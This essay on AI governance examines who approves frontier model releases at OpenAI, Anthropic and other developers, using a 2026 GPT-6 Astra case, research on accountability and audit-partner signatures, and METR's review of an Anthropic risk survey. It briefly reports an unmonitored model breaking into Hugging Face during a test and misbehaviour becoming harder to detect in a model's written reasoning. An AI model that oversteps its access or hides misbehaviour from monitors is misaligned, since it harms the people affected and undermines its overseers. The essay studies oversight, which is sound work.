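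OpenAI also treats marginal risk differently from Anthropic. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first assess that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's marginal-risk exception changes who has to agree, but at OpenAI the decision stays with the CEO or a delegate unless the Board steps in.

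As with releases, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The CEO can therefore both set the standard and rule that a model has met it. OpenAI involves more people in revising its Frontier Governance Framework. Its legal department manages revisions and presents the important ones to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for the purposes of EU law. The Frontier Governance Framework refers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who approves a deployment.

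### GPT-6 Astra, from pause to release

In the summer of 2026, a case arose under these rules that OpenAI had only partly planned for. Its April 2025 framework contained no safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI wrote that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before reaching that level. The rule for a Critical model was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified adequate standards.

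In July 2026 OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team, which had been responsible for the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company described the move as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. The framework gives formal roles to the Safety Advisory Group, the CEO and the Board, so the written decision rights did not depend on the team. But if the work of designing tests and writing reports went to people with less time or expertise, the decision-makers would have had poorer evidence.

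OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra and delayed the wider release while it tightened security controls, according to *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026).

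Later in August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. One reason was the finding about Astra. The other was that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that nobody was monitoring that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. The Next Web reported several immediate measures:

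- OpenAI stopped about two weeks of training aimed at preparing models for release.
- It put its largest planned training run on hold, along with a significant share of its Astra and cybersecurity research.
- It required new monitoring for its most capable training runs. Small programs called classifiers check the model's internal signals at every token, or fragment of text, and aim to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. They add roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost.

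OpenAI also promised to involve outside organisations in the rewrite. The measures it announced concerned monitoring, security and the pace of training. The Next Web reported no change to who makes the final decision, and none of the measures would take that decision away from the CEO.

The wording of the "halt" rule does not settle whether the pause satisfied it. OpenAI kept running Astra with access to software tools, under the new monitoring, from 7 August. A strict reader could object that OpenAI was still working on a model that might be Critical, when no Critical standard existed yet. The Frontier Governance Framework gives this objection some support, because in it OpenAI describes having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the threshold and had to run the model to find out. Under the framework, the CEO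 or a delegate would make the final decision on this question, subject to the Board.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that, based on more evidence and further tests, it believed Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The announcement also covered the safeguards OpenAI now required at this level. OpenAI therefore specified its Critical safeguards before the release, but it had started rewriting its framework only after a model might already have met the threshold.

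OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. It includes evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in testing led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. InfoQ also reports a known limitation, which is that misbehaviour had become substantially harder to detect by reading the model's written reasoning. Whoever approved the release accepted that weakness in one safeguard. The new classifiers may partly make up for it because they examine the model's internal signals instead.

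OpenAI first gave Astra to some organisations and limited its cybersecurity functions to defence, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (4 September 2026). The company planned to open the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Each stage widens access to a Critical model. The framework calls for a new review when a change in deployment is significant enough that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply, so one launch may involve several approvals.

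Less than four weeks passed between the first public warning and the release. OpenAI presented the Critical designation as the company's judgement, writing "We now believe". Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes that kind of determination, but leadership has power over all final decisions. The CEO, Sam Altman, or someone he designated is responsible for accepting the residual risk and approving the release. We can infer from these rules that one of them approved it, but not which one, or whether the group recommended the release or something narrower.

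Several people at OpenAI spoke about the events under their own names. Altman said it was "a good time to slow down", Pachocki explained the missing monitoring, and Mia Glaese, who leads safety work, described how far the company was from normal operations. These statements show who spoke for OpenAI in August, but they don't record who approved the release in September or on what conditions.

OpenAI showed soon afterwards that it could decide against a launch. At the end of September, it pulled the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1, after widespread security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*).

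### A person, an office or "leadership"

Some ways of identifying the approver in a policy are much more useful to an outsider than others. A policy can give a person's name, as the hospital's record does. It can name an office, such as the CEO, and anyone can then look up who held that office on the day. Or it can refer to "leadership", and a journalist or a court would then have to ask the company whom to question. It is practical for a policy to name an office, because the rule has to remain in force when people change jobs. That reason doesn't apply to the record of a particular release, which concerns one decision on one date.

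Anthropic assigns the final decision to two positions. OpenAI assigns it to the CEO, who may delegate it, and an outsider who doesn't know about the delegation will question the wrong person. OpenAI could solve this without changing its framework by publishing who made the decision.

A CEO can also publicly take personal responsibility for a decision. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Because Amodei announced the pause under his own name, the public knows whom to ask about it, but his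 name does not show what part the Responsible Scaling Officer or the Board played.

Four other large developers describe the decision more briefly: Google DeepMind in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Meta in its *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI in its *Risk Management Framework*. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each text. Later editions of the four 2025 texts may assign the decision differently.

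| Company and date of text | Who decides | Person, office or "leadership" | Who advises | Power to reverse | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the Board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Two named offices | Subject experts, other staff and usually outsiders | No specific power. The Board and Trust hear afterwards | A Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions |
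| OpenAI, April 2025 | CEO or a delegate | One named office, or an unnamed delegate | Safety Advisory Group | The Board | Test results and reasons for major releases, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A corporate governance body | Named councils, given as examples | Staff who prepare the safety case | None set out | Aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks to the public |
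| Microsoft, February 2025 | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | A group of offices, without titles | Staff who send a recommendation | General board oversight | The model's capabilities, limitations and risk level |
| Meta, February 2025 | A leadership team | Unnamed leadership | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | None set out | Model cards and research papers |
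| xAI, August 2025 | No approver specified for releases | Unnamed "risk owners" | None set out | None set out | May publish test results and reviews of its own compliance |

Google DeepMind's councils include one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. An outsider can ask which council approved a model, but cannot tell from the approval which members agreed. Microsoft's wording suggests a small group of senior people, any of whom may delegate the decision. Meta's "leadership team" could include almost anyone near the top of the company.

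xAI planned to appoint risk owners, each responsible for reducing a particular risk. Such a person may still lack the authority to accept what remains of it, and a risk owner who thinks a model is too dangerous needs to know who can stop the release.

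## How naming the approver can improve accountability

If OpenAI published the name of the person who approved GPT-6 Astra, outsiders would know whom to question, but that person could still ignore them. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

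Naming the approver only identifies the actor. In the hospital example, the trust's board could be the forum for M. Hartley, the chief executive who accepted the risk. The board would need the power to summon Hartley, ask why 48 faulty letters a year seemed tolerable, and act if the answer was poor. Just sending the board a copy of the approval record would inform it but would not hold Hartley to account.

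The consequences can be mild, such as bad publicity, and Bovens requires only that they be possible. Someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman who investigates complaints often has no power to punish anyone, but a parliament can act on the findings. Openness alone does not meet his definition, because people can publish information without having to answer to anyone in particular. Outsiders can base questions on a system card, but it does not oblige anyone at the company to answer them. For OpenAI's releases, the Board comes closest to being a forum, since it can demand reports and reverse decisions.

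### The problem of many hands

Naming an approver is supposed to solve what the political theorist Thompson (1980) called the problem of many hands. In his account, which is the standard one, so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The same problem arises when an AI system is released. One team chooses the training data, another writes the tests, a third builds the filters, and a manager sets the launch date. If the system hurts someone, each can truthfully say that their part was small and that others were supposed to catch the fault.

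Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, applied the idea to software and added three more barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of programs while disclaiming liability for them. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The overdoses had several causes, including programming errors, inadequate testing and the removal of hardware locks that had protected patients on earlier machines. Treating bugs as inevitable is an especially difficult problem for AI because developers really can't remove every fault, so a fault that a careless team should have caught may be mistaken for one that nobody could have prevented.

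The argument for naming one approver can be set out in five premises:

1. Many people contribute to the harm from an AI release, and no contributor seems to answer for it.
2. The release also depends on a decision, and one person can have the power to make it either way.
3. That person knows the main risks, or ought to.
4. If the person's name is on record, somebody will demand an explanation and be able to attach consequences.
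5. A person who expects this will decide more carefully.

If all five hold, naming one approver ensures that somebody answers for the release, and it also makes a harmful release less likely.

Many people contribute to an AI system, but that excuses each of them less than they may think. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Anyone who accepts it from one employee has to accept it from the next, until nobody is responsible. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but easy to say who skipped a safety precaution at the well. An organisation that records who ran each test can therefore identify some of the people responsible without naming an overall approver.

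Approvers who have the power on paper to say yes or no may still claim that they had no real choice. Thompson compares officials who make this claim with a ship's captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or let the ship sink. The captain still makes a choice, but it is fair to judge that choice only against the options available. An approver who could have delayed a launch by a month has to explain why they didn't, even if they could not have cancelled it.

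*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, cites work holding that overseers are morally responsible for a harm only if they contributed to it and understood why it happened and how to prevent it. Read strictly, the requirement of understanding would excuse almost everyone who approves an AI system, because the harm often comes from faults nobody has found. Under Thompson's more workable standard, executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Hartley could not have predicted which patient's letter would omit an allergy, but according to the record, up to 120 drafts a year might.

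The fourth premise is the weakest, because recording a name does not create a forum that can question the approver. At a frontier developer, most people with the information to do so work for the company, and some owe their positions to the approver.

Even if every premise holds, the approver can answer only for the decision to release a system, not for what everyone else did. Thompson points out that a large disaster usually exceeds the sum of the individual faults behind it. Naming one person can even protect the others. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) observes that when a political leader "takes responsibility", the leader usually suffers little and the search for other responsible people often stops.

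### Do people take more care when they must answer?

Attribution, a reliable record of who decided what and when, may lead approvers to take more care before deciding, help investigators find the cause of a problem sooner, and let people know where to send objections. Researchers have mostly studied whether approvers take more care, and their results are mixed.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychological research on how having to justify oneself affects judgement. They concluded that it makes people think harder and more self-critically only under specific conditions. Before forming an opinion, people have to learn that they will be answerable for it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people reached the decision.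 Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do nothing good for judgement.

People who expect to be questioned can prepare without thinking hard. If they know what the audience wants, they can simply say it. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments in their own defence. People who don't know what the audience thinks and have not yet taken a position have to anticipate objections from every side, as an approver should.

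Many approvals of AI systems probably don't meet these conditions. A chief executive who has already announced a launch date and answers to a board that plainly wants the revenue has a position to defend and an audience with known views, so accountability may only improve the executive's arguments for approval. A company that wants naming to improve the decision should tell the approver before the test results arrive that they will face questions, and should include at least one questioner whose opinion the approver can't guess.

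Results from experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says and overlook signs that it is wrong, are similarly conditional. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, half with a computer aid that announced when they needed to act. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44).

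If people make more errors when they hand responsibility to a machine, holding them accountable might reduce those errors. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this with students in a similar simulation. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had earlier imposed accountability on professional pilots, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps formal accountability adds little for professionals because whether they feel accountable is already settled.

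Later work on AI has not settled the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes if doing so took extra effort. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues gave people an AI system's recommendations on job applicants and varied the instructions. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, reminding people that they were responsible for the final choice did not help, but showing them more detailed data about each applicant did. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that changing people's incentives significantly reduced their overreliance on AI advice. What people stand to gain or lose seems to matter more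 than whether somebody has told them they are responsible.

Programmers who review code written by AI agents usually approve it under their own account name. Even so, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that repeat reviewers became more lenient. Their approval rate for code from one agent, Copilot, rose by 9.1 percentage points. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval rates rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for each agent, which suggests a change in the reviewers and not just in one agent. But all the agents may have improved, and the data cannot show what anonymous reviewers would have done.

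All of this evidence comes from people who check single outputs. Accountability could affect the approver of a whole system more strongly, because that role is more public, but the approver also has more opportunity to prepare a defence. No experiment seems to have compared AI releases that had a named approver with releases that did not.

### Audit partners who have to sign

Auditing is a closer comparison because the partner who leads an audit of a company's accounts relies on evidence a team has gathered, gives one judgement on the whole, and may not learn for years whether it was right. Several countries have started requiring the partner to sign the audit report personally or disclose their name, so researchers can compare audits before and after the change.

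Audits in Britain appeared to improve after partners had to sign audit reports. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that abnormal accruals fell in the first year of the requirement. These are the parts of reported profit that depend on accounting estimates and look out of line with the company's business, and managers can use them to flatter the results. Fewer companies reached an earnings target that they may have been tempted to hit artificially, and more auditors stated reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that financial analysts had better information about British companies after the change, partly because the audits had improved.

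The Dutch results were different. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared audits in the Netherlands before and after partners had to sign, using Britain, which introduced its rule at a different time, as a control. They found no substantial change on several measures of quality, and their calculations suggested that they had enough data to detect a change large enough to matter economically.

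The United States chose a weaker rule after a long dispute. In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, proposed that partners sign audit reports in their own names. The board expected "the act of signing itself" to make them feel more accountable. The large accounting firms objected that partners already cared about their reputations, and that signing would expose them to lawsuits and make a team's work look like one person's. Under the compromise in force since January 2017, the partner still signs only the firm's name. The firm discloses the partner's name on a separate form, which it can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing.

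Two studies of the first year under this rule reached different conclusions. In *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) found higher audit quality, higher fees and shorter delays than in the year before. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) also found that several measures had improved from the previous year, but they then checked for the same changes in two groups of companies that the rule should not have affected. One group had already disclosed the partner's name at the annual shareholder meeting, and the other had received its audit reports just before the rule took effect.

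Suppose a quality score rises from 70 to 75 at companies whose auditors have just started naming the partner, and from 68 to 73 at companies where the name was already public. Both scores rise by 5 points, so the effect of naming is zero and something else explains the improvement. Using comparisons of this kind, Cunningham and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on eight of nine measures of quality. They could rule out large effects on those eight, but not modest ones. On the ninth measure, companies reported bad news in their earnings sooner relative to good news. Fees rose by about 4 per cent relative to the first comparison group, but not significantly relative to the second.

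The choice of comparison group explains the disagreement between the two American studies fairly well, but it can't explain the one between the British and Dutch studies, since both used foreign companies for comparison. Timing may have contributed to that disagreement. The British rule came in during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious, and comparison with foreign companies may not fully remove the crisis's effect. Also, no one can observe audit quality directly, so each study relies on indirect measures that may change for unrelated reasons.

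The rules also differed. British partners signed the report, while American partners had their names entered on a form that few readers of the report would look up. American auditors also already faced frequent lawsuits and an active regulator, so publishing the partner's name may have added little. In all three countries, the accounting firm knew who led each audit before the rule changed. The studies therefore measured the effect of telling outsiders who led the audit, which is a smaller change than making somebody responsible for the first time.

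For AI developers, this suggests that publishing the approver's name would do little to improve decisions where the approver already answers to a demanding board or regulator. It might do more where nobody outside the company has been able to question the approver. The British result is some evidence for this, though fairly weak.

The PCAOB's idea that signing itself has a psychological effect needs particular caution, because a famous study of signatures has been retracted. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In its field experiment, customers of a car insurer who signed at the top appeared to admit to driving about 10 per cent more miles. In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues published six further experiments, including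 a direct repeat of one laboratory study with 1,235 people, and found no effect. The following year the blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. The study compared two places for a signature, so its failure does not prove that signing is useless, but it provides no reason to expect more honesty from an approver who signs.

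### Investigations and objections

A name also helps investigators, and this benefit depends less on psychology. The US commission that investigated why the government had not prevented the attacks of September 11, 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have split the commission. Thompson argues that this weakened its recommendations. The commission reported that agencies had not shared information but did not identify who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which jobs to redesign. He wants investigators to find out who did what even if they intend to punish nobody, because otherwise they cannot tell a person's mistake from a defect in the organisation.

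In the hospital example, suppose a patient is hurt in June because a letter left out an allergy. An investigator with the approval record can ask Hartley on the first day what evidence there was on missing allergies, and ask J. Moran, who vouched for the test results, whether the extra tests took place. Without the record, the investigator has to reconstruct the decision from emails and from people's memories, which will have changed after they heard about the injury. The record helps the investigator even if it didn't make Hartley more careful, and it doesn't have to be published as long as the investigator can get it.

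People who want to object need to know the approver's name earlier, while the decision can still be stopped. A pharmacist who notices in February that clinicians have stopped comparing drafts with the medication chart needs to know then that Hartley can suspend the system. A name that appears only in a later filing, as on the American audit form, comes too late. Bovens would call the pharmacist's warning an input to the decision rather than accountability, which for him comes afterwards. But if the trust records that the pharmacist warned Hartley, the board can ask in June why Hartley did nothing.

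### What naming costs

An approver who will answer personally for harm has a reason to refuse too often. If a hospital system would prevent 50 serious errors a year and cause five, the five patients it harms can complain about the approver. If the approver refuses, nobody will know which 50 patients the system would have helped. The body that approvers answer to can reduce this bias by asking them to justify refusals as well as approvals, although people will rarely ask it to do so.

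The accounting firms predicted a milder form of defensiveness, in which named partners would protect themselves by ordering unnecessary checks and consultations at the client's expense. The higher fees in Britain and in one of the two American comparisons are consistent with that, but they could equally reflect useful extra work. At an AI developer, a named approver might similarly demand another round of tests that could not change the decision.

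Naming may also change who is willing to approve. In *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, Deng, Kim and Ye (2019) use a mathematical model to argue that disclosing audit partners' names can distort which partner takes which client, which affects the quality or price of audits. By the same logic, an executive with a good reputation might avoid the riskiest AI systems and leave them to someone with less to lose, even though those systems most need an experienced approver.

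A person whose name is on a controversial release may also face abuse, threats or legal claims. An organisation can limit this by giving the name to its board, regulator and staff, and publishing only the person's position. That preserves most of the value for investigations and internal objections, but outsiders then depend on the regulator or the board to ask questions.

### One approver, joint approvers or a committee

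Organisations often add approvers when a decision is risky, which in theory works well. Suppose one careful approver would refuse 80 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the others are equally good and judge independently, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Dangerous systems refused | Acceptable systems refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 80 per cent | 10 per cent |
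| Two joint approvers, each with a veto | 96 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Committee of three, deciding by majority | 90 per cent | 3 per cent |

If two approvers each have a veto, a dangerous system gets through only if both miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but an acceptable system also needs both to approve it. The committee wrongly approves and wrongly rejects fewer systems than a single approver does, because two members have to be wrong at once.

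These figures hold only if each person works as hard as they would alone, and people often don't. Skitka also compared 48 students who used the flight simulator alone with 48 pairs. The pairs caught no more of the automation's errors, even though the experimenters had told both members to watch for them. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a busy executive has other work. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as people working alone.

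If each of the two joint approvers relaxed enough to catch only 55 per cent of dangerous systems, the pair would do no better than one careful person. If each committee member caught only 60 per cent, the committee would refuse about 65 per cent, which is worse than one careful approver. Relaxing is tempting on a committee because, even when all three members are careful, one member's vote changes the outcome on a dangerous system only when the other two disagree, which happens 32 per cent of the time. It is also hard for approvers to judge independently when they all read the same summary and know what the chief executive wants.

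Approval by committee also weakens accountability. A forum can ask a single approver, or each joint approver separately, for an explanation, since each of them could have stopped the release. A committee member can say that the others outvoted them, and unless the committee recorded its votes, every member can say so. Bovens thinks it is usually unfair to hold all the members of an organisation equally answerable, because this ignores what each of them did, though it can work for a small body, such as a cabinet, whose members decide together. It might work for Google DeepMind's councils if outsiders knew who sat on them.

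Joint approval makes sense when the two people have different knowledge or interests, as Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer might, but it adds little when two executives share a budget and a bonus. For most releases, a better arrangement is for several people to examine the system separately and submit their views in writing before hearing the others', and for one named person then to decide. OpenAI's rules come close to this, although the advisory group's recommendation can hide what most of its members think. If the Board received the individual views with the decision, directors could ask the chief executive about the objections as well as the advice.

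## What stated reasons add

Stated reasons are the approver's written grounds for a decision, including the objections considered. A signature alone doesn't show directors that anyone raised an objection, so they can't know to ask the approver about it. If the approver writes the reasons before the outcome is known, other people can see which evidence the approver relied on and what the approver assumed. They can later check those assumptions or argue that the evidence never supported the conclusion.

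### Two justifications for the same system

Suppose M. Hartley, the chief executive in the hospital example, approves the discharge-summary system and gives one line of reasons: "Risks reviewed and acceptable." In June a patient has a severe reaction to a drug because a letter left out an allergy. Hartley's line could apply to almost any program, so an investigator can learn from it only that Hartley claimed to have considered the risks. The investigator can't learn whether Hartley knew that nobody had measured how often clinicians notice a missing allergy, whether anyone objected, or whether Hartley thought about waiting.

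A rule that requires reasons will produce many lines like this one, because boilerplate is quick to write and nobody can prove it wrong. The trust can make boilerplate harder to write by requiring answers to specific questions. The table shows what Hartley might have written under such a rule, and includes one more invented piece of evidence that the trust previously lacked. Pharmacists checked 1,000 letters that clinicians had written without the system and found that five omitted a medication change. At that rate, 40,000 letters a year would include about 200 with such an omission.

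| Part | What Hartley wrote in January | What the investigator can ask in June |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Letters that the system drafts and a clinician checks will omit fewer medication changes than letters clinicians write alone | Was this the right comparison, given that it leaves out allergies? |
| Evidence | About 48 omissions a year with the system, against about 200 now | Have the pharmacists' monthly checks found more than this? |
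| Limitation | Nobody has measured how often clinicians notice a missing allergy | Did anyone measure it afterwards? |
| Alternative rejected | Waiting until 31 March for the supplier's automatic allergy check. The delay would mean about 30 more letters with a medication change missing | Was avoiding those 30 letters worth the risk of a missed allergy? |
| Dissent | J. Moran, the lead pharmacist, wanted to wait because a missed allergy can kill. Hartley replied that the allergy list would appear beside every draft | Did clinicians look at the list? |
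| Finding that would reverse the decision | An omitted allergy in any of the 2,000 extra test drafts, or no automatic check by 31 March | Did either happen and, if so, why was the system still running? |

The investigator now knows on the first day that Hartley had heard the warning about allergies and was relying on the on-screen list. If the supplier missed the March deadline and the system kept running, Hartley ignored a condition Hartley had set. That needs an explanation even if the January decision was sound.

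The last row is useful only if the trust is likely to notice when the decision should be reversed. If the system omits an allergy in one draft per 1,000, 2,000 extra tests have about an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one omission (1 − 0.999^2000). If Hartley had promised to reconsider "if serious concerns arise", nobody could say in June whether that condition had been met.

### Judging the decision or the result

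The patient's injury doesn't prove that Hartley decided badly, since a careful decision can have a bad result. Researchers distinguish outcome accountability, in which people answer for their results, from process accountability, in which they answer for how they reached the decision. When harm is rare, results are a poor guide to how well people decided. If each of 100 reckless approvals has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster within a year, about 98 will look fine at the end of it. To judge the process, a board needs to know what the approver was thinking at the time, and the main use of written reasons is to record that.

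Accountability can improve judgement in laboratory experiments. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites studies in which accountability made people's probability estimates better calibrated, so that events they called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. Many researchers preferred process accountability, in which people answer for how they reach a decision, fearing that people who answered for results would become anxious and think less clearly. But most of the experiments lasted a single session and used tasks whose answers the experimenters already knew.

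A forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency tested the idea for ten months in 2014 and 2015. It involved 1,850 people and up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, the quality of their process, or both equally. Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations. The other half came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often.

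The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives a 75 per cent chance to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the group accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, the group accountable for process scored 0.33, and the group accountable for both scored 0.30. The gap between the accuracy and process groups grew over the season. A group accountable for neither scored 0.41, but the researchers had recruited its members differently, so that comparison is weaker.

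Forecasters held accountable for their process wrote more persuasive explanations than those held accountable for outcomes. Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6 per cent of the explanations they saw from the process group, compared with 8.2 per cent for the outcome group. These changes made readers more accurate 85 per cent of the time, but the process group's explanations did not produce larger improvements than anyone else's. A board that rewards approvers for good explanations may therefore get more persuasive explanations without better decisions.

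The results apply only partly to approvers. The forecasters got feedback about three times a month and could learn from it. An approver gets far less feedback and can't easily tell skill from luck. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, a 2017 dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally did not improve judgement on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse, although certain types helped in some settings. The decision to release a frontier model can be politically charged and have random results.

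Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, describe how people err when conditions change, either by sticking too closely to the rules or by straying too far from them. An approver who answers only for process might follow a checklist written for last year's model. Making approvers answer for both process and results seems the safest choice, because forecasters in the tournament who did so were about as accurate individually as those who answered only for results. Their explanations were also nearly as persuasive as those of forecasters who answered only for process.

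### What developers promise to write down

Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to give the evidence about its models, the safeguards, and the remaining risk from each threat. The company must explain "whether, and if so why," it believes the benefits justify the risks. It must also review the previous report, including any safeguards that it didn't operate as described. This review lets readers check whether the assumptions behind an earlier decision held.

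Anthropic has published much more about the risks than about how it weighs them against the benefits. In its February 2026 report, about four pages cover the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier, and the risk-benefit determination takes up less than a page (p. 91). That leaves little room to explain how much risk would have been too much. According to a Benzinga article that Webull republished, Anthropic said in August that its models still passed its "societal cost-benefit test", although this could change as they became more capable.

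In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The document must include reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold, a requirement similar to the last row of Hartley's table. For GPT-6 Astra, one such condition might be that the new classifiers miss misbehaviour that the model's written reasoning also fails to reveal. OpenAI also promises to add safety margins and to treat a one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later get more out of it. But OpenAI could document a justification without publishing it, and outsiders can't point out that a condition has come true if they haven't been able to read it.

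### The survey behind a "very low" risk

Anthropic concluded in its February report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. The fear is that AI able to do the work of top research teams could advance weapons development, or AI itself, faster than society could respond. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, examined this conclusion and the reasons for it in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which is a good example of what outsiders can do with stated reasons.

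Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers and so could not automate AI research. It treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, so it concluded that the risk there was low too. Most of its tests of autonomous work were no longer informative because models did too well on them. Anthropic had already acknowledged that ruling out this level of ability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For Opus 4.6, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

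The most important question put to the 16 people surveyed was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 1 per cent, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people enter any percentage.

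Eleven people chose the lowest answer at first and five did not. Anthropic contacted the five, and four of them then agreed that the chance was below 50 per cent. Anthropic explained that the respondents had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic still reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". In its original review, METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a negative one. It later updated the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

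METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had received only summaries of the conversations. But the follow-up went only to people whose answers implied more risk. The survey's wording also favored answers that implied less risk, since a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also found a gap in the argument. AI could do all the engineering and run all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation, but it could speed up progress enormously.

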